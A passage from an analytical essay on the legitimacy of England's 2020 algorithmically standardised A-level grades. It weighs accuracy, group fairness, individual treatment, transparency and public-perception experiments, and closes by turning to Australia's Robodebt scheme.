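David Johnston, another MP on the House of Commons Education Committee, said that Ofqual had put the number affected at about 0.2% of young people, and asked why it had not got schools to identify them. Taylor replied that Ofqual had used the CAGs to find them. If a school's grades were not generally inflated but one student's stood far above the rest, that student was probably a real outlier. But Ofqual's lawyers had advised that further rules to correct such cases automatically would require arbitrary judgements. Ofqual instead planned for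 students to appeal, and was exploring whether exam boards could tell likely candidates on results day that they had a good case. Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) later confirmed that an appeals process after results had been essential for these students, but the switch to CAGs came before anyone used it.

Halfon asked why Ofqual had not done a trial run on the 2020 data in the two months between receiving the CAGs and issuing results. A trial could not have measured accuracy without exam results, but it could have exposed strange results at particular colleges. Taylor said Ofqual had been looking at anomalies throughout June. If so, the problem was more that Ofqual had no remedy it considered lawful, except an appeal after the harm was done, than that it missed the anomalies.

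This group was too small to explain the scale of the reaction, but its members had an unusually good reason to reject their grades, since the regulator itself did not trust the method in cases like theirs.

### Whether the errors favoured some groups

In August 2020, much of the criticism was about unfairness between rich and poor students. According to Ofqual, among schools and colleges with entries in each of the previous two years, the share of A-levels graded A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. A researcher at the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, called the private schools' rise "eyebrow-raising", Tes reported. The small-entry exception explains at least part of that rise.

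Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that standardisation had nevertheless reduced private schools' advantage. He was comparing the model's grades with unadjusted CAGs, whereas the critics were comparing them with 2019, so both could be right. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) gives him some indirect support, because it found that CAGs too had risen slightly more at private schools than elsewhere, and somewhat less at sixth-form colleges. But it compared CAGs with earlier exam results, not with the model's grades, so it cannot establish that the model narrowed the gap.

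Halfon also raised the treatment of poorer students. He said the difference between CAGs and the model's grades at C and above was 10.42% for students from lower socio-economic groups and 8.34% for those from higher ones. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020), the source of these figures, divides students into three roughly equal groups by the level of child poverty where they live. Both differences are in percentage points. In the poorest group, 85.02% of entries were graded C or above under the CAGs and 74.60% under the model.

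The next table uses the same data to show the gap, in percentage points, between the richest and poorest groups in the share of entries that reached each grade.

| Grade or better | 2019 exams | 2020 CAGs | 2020 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 3.03 | 4.41 | 2.75 |
| A | 7.58 | 8.37 | 7.32 |
| B | 10.22 | 8.10 | 8.84 |
| C | 7.65 | 4.28 | 6.36 |

The gap under the model was narrower than in 2019 at all four grades. It was also narrower than under the CAGs at A* and A, but wider at B and C. Taylor told MPs that moderation had helped strong candidates from disadvantaged communities relative to others, and the A* and A rows support this. He also claimed more broadly that standardised results were better for poorer students than unstandardised ones, which is wrong at B and C.

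Halfon's numbers were accurate, but they don't show that the model was biased. At grade C, poorer students' CAGs had risen further above the previous year's results, so there was more of an increase to remove. Ofqual said this might be because teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged students more, or because groups with lower results have more room to rise, but it warned that firm conclusions were difficult.

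Ofqual also ran a more formal test, using over a million entries in the ten most popular A-level subjects across three years. It estimated how students' backgrounds were related to their grades, after accounting for their GCSEs, and checked whether those relationships had changed in 2020. Ofqual considered only one change large enough to be important. In 2019, boys had done 0.11 of a grade better than girls with similar backgrounds and GCSEs, and in 2020 this lead disappeared. Ofqual considered this the continuation of a trend, since the lead had been 0.16 in 2018, although the 2020 drop was more than twice as large as the previous one. Stratton and colleagues also found that boys had a smaller lead in the CAGs, and could not rule out a slight bias in favour of girls. Teachers had told Ofqual that boys are more likely to make a last-minute push before exams, which is hard to reflect in a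 predicted grade.

These analyses are good evidence that the 2020 process did not make most existing inequalities worse. Their standard of fairness was similarity to earlier years, and Ofqual had designed the model to leave existing gaps unchanged. A model can meet that standard while making many mistakes about individuals, if the mistakes cancel out within each group. In A-level biology, for example, predictions were less accurate at schools with weaker past results. Ofqual pointed out that those schools were not disadvantaged on average, because the errors ran in both directions, but this did not help the students whose grades were too low.

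### The accuracy of the grades that replaced them

If the grades were unacceptable because they were inaccurate, the CAGs that replaced them should have been more accurate. Nobody can check this directly, because no one sat the exams. But Stratton and colleagues found that CAGs were on average around half a grade higher than results in earlier years. If the students of 2020 would have performed about as well in exams as their predecessors, and if most wrong CAGs were wrong by one grade, then about half of all CAGs were too high. The model matched 61% of grades in the 2019 tests. Teachers' errors in ranking students would have lowered that figure in 2020, perhaps by a lot, so the model may not have been better than the CAGs, but there is little reason to think the CAGs were more accurate overall.

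They were not clearly fairer between groups either. Stratton and colleagues concluded that the CAGs had introduced no substantial bias, and that the student and school characteristics they studied explained less than 1% of the variation in A-level grades. But an Ofqual study, reported in Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual*, found that the model's grades would have been "more closely in line" with the patterns of earlier years, though the differences were small.

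The government nevertheless replaced the model's grades with the CAGs, and the immediate crisis ended. This is some evidence against the view that a sufficiently accurate model would have survived, but it does not refute it, because people forgive errors in their own favour and nobody's grade went down under the new policy. The reversal also drew complaints. David Simmonds, an MP on the House of Commons Education Committee, said in September that he was getting many more about its consequences than he had about the original A-level results.

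Inaccuracy explains part of the loss of legitimacy. Students had good reason to doubt a grade that had perhaps a 60% chance of being right, and those Ofqual described as outliers had more reason than most. But the public tolerates a comparable rate of disagreement in exam marking, and it accepted CAGs that were probably no more accurate. A different model probably would not have made the grades acceptable either, since the best of the 11 Ofqual tested was barely better than the one it used.

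Taylor gave MPs an example in which students could object even to an accurate model. Take 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them miss it because something goes wrong on the day. In 2020, Ofqual used statistics and teachers' rankings to decide which students would miss it. Even if the model got the number exactly right, each of those 200 could object that they had never had the chance to sit the exam.

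## The view that the aim was wrong and each student was owed individual judgement

Taylor came to this explanation in stages. Four days before results day, he defended standardisation in *The fairest possible way to recognise students' achievements this year* (2020) as the fairest way to award grades without exams, though he conceded that there was nothing fair about denying young people the exams themselves. Three weeks after the results, he told MPs in his *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that the approach had lost public confidence even when it was "operating exactly as we had intended it to". By the time of his 2021 essay, he thought the aim itself was wrong. "The error was what we asked the algorithm to do," he said in the essay's press release, *Ex head of Ofqual argues failure to learn lessons of 2020 algorithm* (Centre for Progressive Policy,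 2021).

Taylor makes two separate claims: that students would never have accepted the grades, and that they were right not to. In Schools Week's interview, *It was painful personally to me to have been involved*, he said the algorithm was appropriate if fairness is about outcomes, but "that was never going to fly", which is a claim about perceived legitimacy. Booth, in *Ex-Ofqual chair*, had reported him saying the week before that policymakers had made a "gross miscalculation about what was a reasonable and acceptable way to treat people". If the treatment was unreasonable, students had good reason to reject it, and the scheme's actual legitimacy was in question too. Huy Duong, who had sent Ofqual an analysis of one Oxford school's data in June 2020, insisted in a comment on the interview that the result was an ethical problem, not one of public relations. He had warned that the scheme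 had virtually no chance of controlling grade inflation while being fair to individuals.

The explanation is also convenient for a regulator, because it means the fault lay in the policy rather than the model's design, but it still deserves an answer on its merits.

### Taylor's 1,000 students

Suppose nothing distinguishes Taylor's 1,000 students, each with an 80% chance of an A. Without an exam, the government could give every student their most likely grade, an A. That grade would be correct for 800 students, so the government would award 200 too many As.

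Or it could hold the number of As at 800 by choosing 200 students to get a B. If it chose at random, only about 40 of the 200 would be students who would have missed the A anyway. The other 160 would lose an A they would have earned, and 160 of the students given an A would have missed it in the exam. The number of correct grades would fall from 800 to about 680, so in this group, keeping national results steady makes individual grades less accurate. Using teachers' rankings would be more accurate than choosing at random, but only as far as teachers can tell who will miss an A. They can't foresee some of the causes, such as a bad night's sleep before the exam.

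Taylor's example leaves out students who would probably miss an A. Suppose there are also 1,000 students who each have a 20% chance of an A and whose most likely grade is a B. If everyone in both groups gets their most likely grade, there are 1,000 As, the same number that exams would have produced on average, so national results do not rise. But 200 students in the weaker group lose an A that they would have earned. Taylor argues that the government should have let grades rise and offered more university places. That would have helped many of the students in his example, but it would not have removed the unfairness, because some people lose out whenever a prediction replaces a test.

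### Three complaints compared with ordinary exams

A student among Taylor's 200 could complain that they were judged by their school's past, had no chance to affect the result, or were used to keep the national distribution of grades stable. People accept ordinary exams, so it matters which of these complaints would also apply to exams.

In June 2020, Dennis Sherwood, an independent analyst, anticipated the complaint about schools' past results. HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020), a guide from a higher education think tank, reproduces his suggestion that exam boards would have been more honest to tell each school how many of each grade it could have and ask it to fill in the names. After results day, Christian Wakeford, an MP on the House of Commons Education Committee, quoted students as saying "I have got someone else's D". In ordinary exams, a school affects how much its students learn, but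 examiners do not lower a script's mark because the school did badly three years earlier.

*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that a regulator can reasonably adjust teachers' grades based on how a school's past grades compared with its exam results, but that it is unfair to force individual scores into the detailed pattern of a school's earlier results. The fairer adjustment would have been hard to make in 2020, because CAGs were new and no school had a record of them.

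Taylor put most weight on students' lack of a chance to affect their results. In his written statement, he concludes that no grading process will keep public confidence unless people can "affect their fate" by showing what they know in a fair test. Students' classwork and mocks did feed into the rankings, but they had done much of that work without knowing that it would decide their grade, and by August they could do nothing about it. Private candidates, who study outside a school, were among the worst off, because many had no teacher who could grade or rank them. Swan told MPs that about 3,300 of them had received an A-level grade, fewer than in a normal year.

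Exams also produce wrong grades, perhaps at a similar rate. But an exam error concerns something the student wrote, which a second examiner can reread. In 2020, Taylor told the committee, no independent piece of work existed that could settle a dispute. Two years of classwork may reveal more about ability than a few hours in an exam hall, but exams have the advantage that students know beforehand what will count and can prepare for it.

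The complaint about the national distribution is the hardest to defend. Exam boards use statistics every year to help set grade boundaries, so in any year a student one mark short of an A may have missed it partly because of a national prediction. But the 2020 model affected individual students more directly. In a normal year, students compete loosely with the whole country, and a few more marks will get a student over the boundary. The 2020 model in effect gave each large class a fixed set of grades, so a student could generally move up only if a classmate moved down.

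| | Ordinary exams | Model's grades | CAGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School's past results limit a student's grade | No | Yes, except in small classes | Only if the school chose to apply them |
| Student sits a test that decides the grade | Yes | No | No |
| Statistics hold national results steady | Yes | Yes | No |

People accept exams even though statistics hold national results steady, and most accepted CAGs even though nobody had sat a test. Only the model limited grades by schools' past results as a matter of policy. This suggests that Taylor put too much weight on the missing test and too little on the use of other students' results. The evidence is weak, though, because CAGs were also generous, and people may mind the lack of a test only when their grade disappoints them.

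Complaints about CAGs fit both explanations. David Simmonds described students whose schools had given them low grades and who had no recourse. He also spoke to a teacher who had been told that a school with one A* the year before could award only one this year. Swan said Ofqual's guidance contained no such limit, although it suggested that schools check their grades against past results.

### Evidence about groups and decisions about people

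A popular objection to using other people's results as evidence about someone is that it fails to treat them as an individual. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) discusses this kind of inference as statistical discrimination, which means using generalisations about a group to infer something about its members. An employer who rejects a smoker because smokers are less productive on average penalises that applicant for other smokers' behaviour, even if the average is correct.

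The legal scholar Frederick Schauer replies that all judgement generalises. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* illustrates his point with an insurer that charges more for red sports cars because they crash more often. A skilled driver objects, and agrees to install a device that records their driving. Even this more individual assessment relies on generalisation, because the insurer can interpret the recordings only by comparing them with other drivers' recordings. On Schauer's view, the driver's real complaint was that the insurer had ignored a relevant fact, which it may do if finding out would cost more than it is worth. The online magazine UnHerd (2020) had likened the 2020 grades to this kind of insurance quote. A teacher who predicts an A is also generalising, from earlier students who worked in the same way and got one.

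The chapter accepts much of this but questions how Schauer counts the costs. Automated systems often prevent people from supplying a relevant fact that they could easily provide. It is also not obvious why the decision maker's costs alone should determine how much detail is enough.

Group evidence also depends on which group one chooses. For the brilliant student in the earlier example, whose school had no recent A*s, the chance of an A* was 40% based on students with similar GCSEs, but close to zero based on the school's own results. Both figures are correct for their group, and statistics alone cannot settle which one applies to this student. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In a related argument, *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that no purely statistical test for bias can establish that a decision treated someone unfairly because of their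 group. Ofqual's finding that the gaps between groups had barely changed therefore could not answer an individual's complaint. *People are not coins* (2022) goes further, arguing that using group probabilities always violates a right to individual treatment, so fairness between groups only distributes the harm proportionately.

Philosophers of law discuss cases such as a concert where ticket sales show that about 800 of the 1,000 spectators climbed over the fence. The organiser picks one spectator at random and sues. There is an 80% chance that this person climbed the fence, but many people feel that a court should not rule against them on that basis, because the sales figures would look almost the same if this person had paid. A witness's report, by contrast, depends on what the spectator did, even if the witness is less than 80% reliable.

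The students can object that their grades depended partly on evidence their own work could not affect, which is a better argument than objecting to all generalisation. A school's results from 2017 to 2019 would have been the same whether a student in the class of 2020 worked hard or did nothing. The teachers' ranking would probably have been different, and an exam script almost certainly would. The ranking was therefore imprecise evidence about the student, while the number of As available to the class was mostly evidence about other people. An insurer can reasonably rely on evidence about other people because a premium is the price of a risk, but a grade is supposed to record what the student has achieved.

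### The case against decisions by prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a different argument that does not depend on a right to individual treatment. They object to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then use the prediction to make a decision about that person. In their hypothetical state of West Dakota, teenagers need a low predicted accident risk to get a driving licence. Accidents fall at first, but wealth and neighbourhood turn out to predict accidents, so families move to richer areas to improve their children's scores. Teenagers cannot find out why they were rejected.

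Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to such systems:

- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The outcome a model predicts is often a stand-in for what matters, as arrests are for crime.
- The people in the data differ from the people the system judges.
- Much of what happens in people's lives is unpredictable.
- Errors fall unevenly on different groups, and technical changes cannot fix this.
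- A proper way to challenge decisions uses up the promised savings.
- People learn to game the score.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight systems to study closely, including the Allegheny tool and COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They found full or partial evidence that every objection applied to every system. Developers justify these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, so they conclude that the systems fail by those standards. They would presume any such system illegitimate until its developers showed otherwise. The 2024 journal version states the thesis more mildly, claiming that such systems fail on their own terms.

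Ofqual's model is not one of the eight and only partly fits the definition. It was a fairly simple formula that predicted the results of exams nobody would ever sit, but it did decide individuals' grades. Wang and colleagues say their criticisms apply more strongly the closer a system comes to the definition. The objection about unpredictability clearly applies to the students who would have slipped on the day. The gap between a good prediction and a good decision matters too. Taylor told MPs that the real purpose was to let students move on to the next stage of their lives, and that Ofqual might have found a different approach if it had worked on that problem instead of trying to reproduce exam grades. The objection about groups is weaker here, given Ofqual's findings.

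This argument would be much weaker against a model that was accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues treat those qualities as minimum conditions for legitimacy. They mention other conditions, such as open deliberation about competing values, but do not base their argument on them. Their argument therefore gives good support to Taylor's claim that Ofqual was set the wrong task, but less to his claim that no algorithm could have worked.

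One suggested alternative, when something is scarce and merit is hard to predict, is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. In Taylor's example, universities could have treated all 1,000 students as qualified and drawn lots for the 800 places. A lottery would not have let anyone prove themselves either, but the 200 students who missed out would not have been officially recorded as B students.

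### The case for standardising anyway

Someone can accept much of this and still prefer the model to the CAGs. A teacher's judgement is about the individual, but it also depends on how optimistic the teacher is, and a student has no more control over that than over the school's past results. Apsana Begum, another MP on the committee, asked what Ofqual would say to students from cautious schools who now had lower grades than their peers elsewhere. Swan replied that they had not necessarily lost out, because an inflated grade might lead a student onto a course they were not equipped for, though that would have been little comfort to someone who had just missed a place.

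Generous grades also harm students in other years, who are easier to overlook. Lancaster, in *An Argument in Favour of Results by Algorithm*, calls the switch to CAGs "painfully unfair" to earlier and later students, who had to sit exams that, by her figures, give lower results than teachers predict 80% of the time. Taylor's proposal to let grades rise and add university places has the same problem. In June 2021, Schools Week reported warnings from schools that students with top grades had received no offers because universities had awarded too many places the year before. If so, some of the harm from generous grading in 2020 fell on the next year's applicants, who had even less say in the decision.

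Anyone who cares about individuals also has to care about the number of errors, because each wrong grade goes to a particular student. Across 719,000 A-level grades, a method that is five percentage points less accurate produces about 36,000 more wrong grades.

This is a strong answer to the claim that individual judgement is always fairer. It is weaker as a defence of what happened to Taylor's 200. An insurer has to predict because nobody can observe next year's driving, whereas the government itself had cancelled the exams that would have provided better evidence. Wang and colleagues allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if no alternative would avoid its faults without causing other serious harm, so the legitimacy of England's system depends largely on what else the country could have done. Germany went ahead with exams. One MP told the committee that it had done so "pretty well",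 while Taylor said the plan had met strong resistance there. Booth reported that Taylor also thought ministers were probably right that neither socially distanced exams nor a leaving certificate would have won public confidence.

### What a more accurate model could have changed

Taylor told MPs it was "exactly the wrong conclusion" to think a better algorithm would have made the grades fair. He is mostly right about better algorithms of the same kind. Even a model that predicted every school's results perfectly could give the As to the wrong students. It would also still limit how many of each grade a class could get, which is what students meant when they said they had someone else's D.

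He goes too far if he means every possible algorithm. Better evidence about each student, such as coursework on common tasks marked outside the school, could have made grades more accurate and reduced the need to rely on the school's history. If students had known in advance that this work would count, they would also have had a chance to affect their grades. But such a system would be fairer largely because it would be more like an exam.

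Suppose instead that a model could identify exactly which 200 students would miss their A. They would lose only the chance to sit the exam, since it would not have given them a better grade. That loss seems small if the prediction is certain, but it grows as the prediction becomes less certain, because sitting the exam is how a student can prove the prediction wrong. Perhaps four in ten grades were wrong, so the chance to sit an exam mattered a great deal.

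The autumn exams in the original plan would have made the model's grade provisional, since a student who thought it was wrong could have sat the exam to show it. Taylor said in a written statement that losing this option "significantly shifted the public acceptability" of the grades. If students had kept that option, the same model with the same error rate would have had a much better claim to legitimacy.

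## The view that openness and public involvement were missing

Taylor came to believe that no process could have won acceptance for grades that students had no chance to affect. The Office for Statistics Regulation, in its 2021 review of the four UK grading models, agreed that acceptance was unlikely because the task was new, time was short, and the results decided young people's futures on the day they came out. But it thought the exam regulators could have earned more confidence by being more open about what their models could do and letting more people examine them before results day.

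### What the review found

The watchdog did not set out to judge each regulator's performance, and it found that all of them had acted with honesty and integrity. But it thought there had been too little doubt about whether a model could predict a single grade for every student in every subject while also holding national standards steady and disadvantaging no group. The regulators had not fully communicated how uncertain the predictions were. For example, a student in England who got a B was not told that an exam might well have produced an A or a C.

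The regulators also did not publish full details of their methods in advance. They were still developing the models, they did not want to make students anxious, and they worried about how schools would change the grades they submitted. The last worry was reasonable, because a school that knew England's rule for small classes, for example, would have known in which subjects its generous grades would stand. But withholding the details meant that Ofqual's accuracy figures came out on the same day as the grades, too late for anyone to act on them.

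The regulators had consulted many exam experts, but the Office for Statistics Regulation saw limited agreement among professional statisticians about the methods. It thought more statisticians might have agreed if the regulators had opened the methods to wider outside challenge. It also found that the regulators had mostly checked results for groups. They did little human review of individual results before release and expected appeals to deal with any problems. The press then concentrated on students whose grades were far below their teachers' predictions, a concern the Office considered predictable.

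Public engagement had the same weakness. The regulators ran consultations and made explanatory videos, but when they tested whether people would accept the approach, they asked mainly about how grades would be calculated, not how the results would affect individuals. This may help explain why 89% of respondents to Ofqual's consultation agreed with the model's aims in April, but so many people rejected its results in August. It was easier to agree in April that grades should be comparable with the previous year's, because nobody yet knew whose grades would have to fall.

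The review sets out three principles for public bodies. The first is to be open and trustworthy, which includes disclosing a model's aims and limitations and acting on feedback. The second is to be rigorous throughout, with clear accountability and a full range of experts. The third is to meet a real need, which involves considering whether a model is the right approach, testing its acceptability with every affected group, and being clear about when and why people can appeal.

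The Office for Statistics Regulation also feared that public bodies would learn the wrong lesson and avoid useful models. It quoted Williamson's promise for the 2021 grades: "This year, we will put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms." In *Securing public confidence in algorithms*, its director general, Ed Humpherson, complained that public debate about algorithms "veers between blind optimism in their potential and complete rejection". The fear was justified to the extent that teachers' grades had been more welcome than the model's without being clearly more accurate.

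### Whether openness would have saved the grades

The Office for Statistics Regulation took the failure of all four models as a sign that public bodies everywhere had something to learn. But the failure fits Taylor's claim just as well, because if four different processes all failed, perhaps any process would have.

However, the four failures provide less evidence than four independent cases would. All four models relied partly on schools' past results, and none of the regulators published its full method in advance. Scotland's reversal also came first, so students elsewhere could see that protest worked. Since no part of the UK tried an open process, the comparison cannot show what one would have achieved.

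The CAGs, which replaced the model's grades, are better evidence against the openness view. They had no published formula and no outside test of their accuracy, so the process was worse than Ofqual's by the review's principles, yet most people accepted it. If people accepted the CAGs mainly because the grades were generous, a lack of openness was not their main objection to the model.

A more promising argument for openness is that it would have led to a different policy. Duong, Sherwood and the Royal Statistical Society had raised serious objections by June, without seeing the finished method. With full details in the spring, critics could have pressed ministers about the students the model was likely to misgrade while there was still time to arrange extra university places or exams that universities would wait for. This would have made the grades more legitimate, as well as improving people's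 view of them. The model might also have been abandoned by midsummer.

Some of the review's criticisms matter regardless of what the public would have thought. A student has good reason to object if an official certificate makes a grade look more certain than the evidence supports. Telling the student about the uncertainty would have been more honest, but it would not have made the grade more accurate.

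### Experiments on errors, stakes and human involvement

Researchers have studied what makes people accept automated decisions by describing invented cases and changing one feature at a time. For *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) recruited 599 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read 30 short scenarios; 294 people rated decisions by a computer program, and 305 rated decisions by human officials. They used a slider, scored from −100 to +100, to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate".

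The scenarios covered five decisions: which potholes to fix, which schools get funds, where police patrol, which health services a patient receives and which prisoners get parole. The error rate varied from 10% to 50%. For the computer program, the organisation either told citizens about it, hired a professional to oversee the decision, or did neither. These were the average ratings:

| Who decides | Average rating |
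|---|---|
| Program, with a professional hired to oversee it | 8.9 |
| Program, with citizens told about it | −3.9 |
| Human officials | −8.7 |
| Program, with neither | −26.4 |

Oversight helped most where the stakes were high. Compared with merely telling citizens about the program, it added 19 points for parole but only about two for potholes, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Errors mattered too. Each extra ten percentage points of error cost the program 10.8 points and human officials 14.8, so respondents were harder on people than on machines. Programs that were wrong 40% of the time, close to the English model's rate in the 2019 tests, averaged −19.7. (A grade that is one step out is usually a milder mistake than wrongly keeping someone in prison, so the comparison is rough.)

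Waldman and Martin also found that people disliked decisions based on general data, and they connect this with the protests against England's grades. The connection is loose, because their "general data" came from the person's own web browsing, whereas students objected to the use of other people's results.

Other studies also find that people prefer some human involvement, but they differ on how much. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a German experiment by Starke and Lünich in which people considered AI more legitimate when it supported human decision makers than when it replaced them. Participants consistently saw fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026), a survey about medical decisions, found that people's views of fairness were more closely linked to confidence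 in the clinician using the system than to trust in the technology. A survey of this kind cannot establish causation.

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), the widest collection of evidence, reviewed 39 studies, 23 of them conducted in the United States. Fourteen compared human decisions with algorithmic ones, and their results conflict. Marcinkowski and colleagues found that people considered algorithmic university admissions fairer than human ones, while several studies of hiring and criminal justice found the opposite, mainly because respondents thought algorithms ignored context. Nagtegaal found that people rated a combination of human and algorithm as fairest for complex decisions. But Newman and colleagues, who studied hiring and other employment decisions, found that people rated an algorithm with human oversight as fairer than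 an algorithm alone but less fair than a purely human decision. Waldman and Martin's respondents rated algorithms with human oversight above purely human decisions.

Two of the studies in the review found that people consider an algorithm fairer when it decides in their favour. Lee and colleagues found that people saw a result as less fair the further it was from what they had predicted. Both findings fit the reaction in August 2020, when many students received lower grades than they had expected, and the calmer reception of the CAGs.

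### Experiments on explanations

"Transparency" can mean letting people inspect an algorithm or telling them why it reached a decision. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested the two separately, using one scenario about a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and another about suspected welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanations raised trust more than access to the algorithm did, and some of the added trust extended to the human official. But the effects were not consistent across the scenarios.

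*A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the work in a different cultural setting. Explanations again raised trust, but this time access mattered too. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*.

Ofqual's technical report gave people access to its method, though late, but it did not explain why any individual student had got a C. An honest explanation for the student ranked 18th in the earlier example would have been that the model predicted 17 grades of B or better for the class, largely from the results of students who had already left. That would probably not have reassured anyone. Starke and colleagues report another finding by Lee and colleagues, that explanations raised perceived fairness when they helped people see that a distribution was equal and lowered it when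 they helped people see that it was uneven. So even if explanations usually increase trust, a clear explanation of an unfair rule may reduce it, and probably should.

### The people affected and the limits of imagined cases

The general public may also be the wrong people to ask. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to weigh faster AI decisions on benefit claims against more wrongful rejections. *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), an earlier version with 2,449 people, found that Americans would accept an increase of about 2.4 percentage points in wrongful rejections for each week saved, and British respondents about five.

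These averages combine people who claimed benefits with people who did not, and the two groups answered differently. On a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), claimants' answers were about six points lower than non-claimants' in both countries. Non-claimants who tried to predict claimants' answers overestimated them by 6.4 points in the American survey and 4.2 in the British one, even though the British respondents could earn money for accuracy. The differences are modest, but a government could test a benefits system on a representative sample and get a reassuring answer mostly from people who do not depend on it.

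Some participants in the British survey were also told that they could appeal to a human. They believed this, but knowing it did not measurably change how they weighed speed against errors. According to *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the Max Planck Society's summary of the published research, the prospect of an appeal slightly increased trust but did not overcome claimants' basic objection.

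*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) separated people's view of a process from their satisfaction with the result by showing every participant decisions that went against their preferences. The 181 online participants considered policy questions such as whether to raise the US minimum wage to $30 an hour. Before seeing the decisions, they were randomly assigned to give an AI system a 45-minute spoken interview about their lives and views or not, and to explore an interactive display of other people's positions and recorded experiences or not. Those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and had more trust and understanding of others, but it did not consistently make them keener to engage with people who disagreed.

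This is encouraging for public involvement, but losing an online vote on the minimum wage has no consequences for a participant, while a student who lost a university place may have had to change their plans for years. Nearly all these experiments have this limitation. Participants judge an official they will never meet, in a case they heard about a minute earlier, and may know facts that are hidden from real applicants. For instance, Waldman and Martin told people exactly how often each system was wrong, which someone with a rejected claim usually doesn't know.

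Researchers also differ in whether they ask about legitimacy, fairness or trust, and people may interpret each word in their own way. Waldman and Martin acknowledge this, and did not design their sample to represent the American population. The experiments are therefore better at showing which features affect people's judgements than at predicting whether people will accept a real system once they receive its first results. People responding to Ofqual's consultation were in effect also judging an imagined case, and their responses gave little warning of the backlash that followed.

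### Six threats to legitimacy

Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022), in *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, distinguish input, throughput and output legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens' preferences shape the system, throughput legitimacy on whether it follows proper rules with adequate checks, and output legitimacy on whether it produces results that people value. They argue that there is "no silver bullet" and that governments need several kinds of safeguard at once.

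An earlier article in Dutch, Meijer, Grimmelikhuijsen and Bovens's *De legitimiteit van het algoritmisch bestuur* (2021), sets out two threats to each type, along with possible remedies:

| Type | Threat | Remedies include |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Elected representatives lose control of political choices that developers make in code | Expert support for parliament, and officials who can spot politically sensitive choices |
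| Input | Citizens have no direct say | Public participation in design and monitoring |
| Throughput | The system breaches privacy or other legal requirements | A legal test before use, with an outside supervisor |
| Throughput | Nobody can see how it works or who is responsible | Disclosure, and a clear division of responsibilities |
| Output | It costs a lot and achieves little | Cost-benefit analysis and regular audits |
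| Output | It produces biased results or removes human contact | Critics on the design team, and a right to have a human reconsider the decision |

The three types can conflict. A system may deliver what people want and still violate basic standards of proper conduct, so success in one respect does not excuse failure in another.

England's grades did fairly well on the first threat because an elected minister had openly set the most important aim. They did worse on the second because students had little say over what the model would do to them, and on the fourth because disclosure came late and responsibility was divided. More openness would have addressed some of these problems, but not the wrong grades or the way the model limited a class by its school's past results, which fits most naturally under output.

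Meijer and colleagues define legitimacy broadly as a felt willingness to obey authority without coercion. This definition describes perceived legitimacy, so a remedy could satisfy it just by making people feel better. Most of their remedies would do more than that. For example, a legal test that stops an unlawful system is worth having even if the public never hears about it.

### Raising acceptance without improving the decision

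The experiments show that people can see a program as more legitimate without being told that its decisions have improved. In Waldman and Martin's results, adding a professional overseer to a program that nobody oversaw or disclosed raised perceived legitimacy by about 34 points, while cutting the program's error rate from 40% to 10% raised it by about 32. The scenarios never said that the overseer corrected anything. Respondents may have assumed so, but the results don't show whether human reviewers catch errors. Waldman and Martin warn against concluding that a human overseer is the best safeguard, and point out that public faith in machines may protect algorithms from scrutiny they need.

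Explanations carry a similar risk. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on police systems that make recommendations to citizens. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested an explanation containing specific instructions for getting the result the person wanted. Explanations in any form increased trust and behaviour that depends on trust. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may be responding to the government's visible effort to explain, regardless of what the explanation contains. If so, a department could gain trust with a letter too vague to reveal a mistake, although this risk would not apply to disclosure that lets outsiders find errors.

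People can also lose confidence in a decision when the decision itself stays the same. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* describes research in which undergraduates could not reliably tell whether a person or an AI system had graded their essays, but became less confident in the grade when they learned that it came from AI.

A public body that wants acceptance could therefore hire an overseer and rewrite its letters. This costs much less than collecting better evidence about each person, and in a survey it might raise acceptance nearly as much. In 2020, public anger forced the government to reconsider Ofqual's grades within four days. If Ofqual had made the same grades more acceptable to the public, the students it had misgraded might have had to keep them.

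## The view that legal authority was missing: Robodebt and other benefit systems

Public anger ended England's calculated grades in four days, but Australia's Robodebt scheme survived it for almost three years. The scheme sent automated debt notices to people who had claimed benefits. Australian newspapers were full of complaints about it in December 2016 and January 2017, but the government didn't abandon it until November 2019, just before a court hearing, after its own lawyers had advised that its method of calculating debts had no legal basis.

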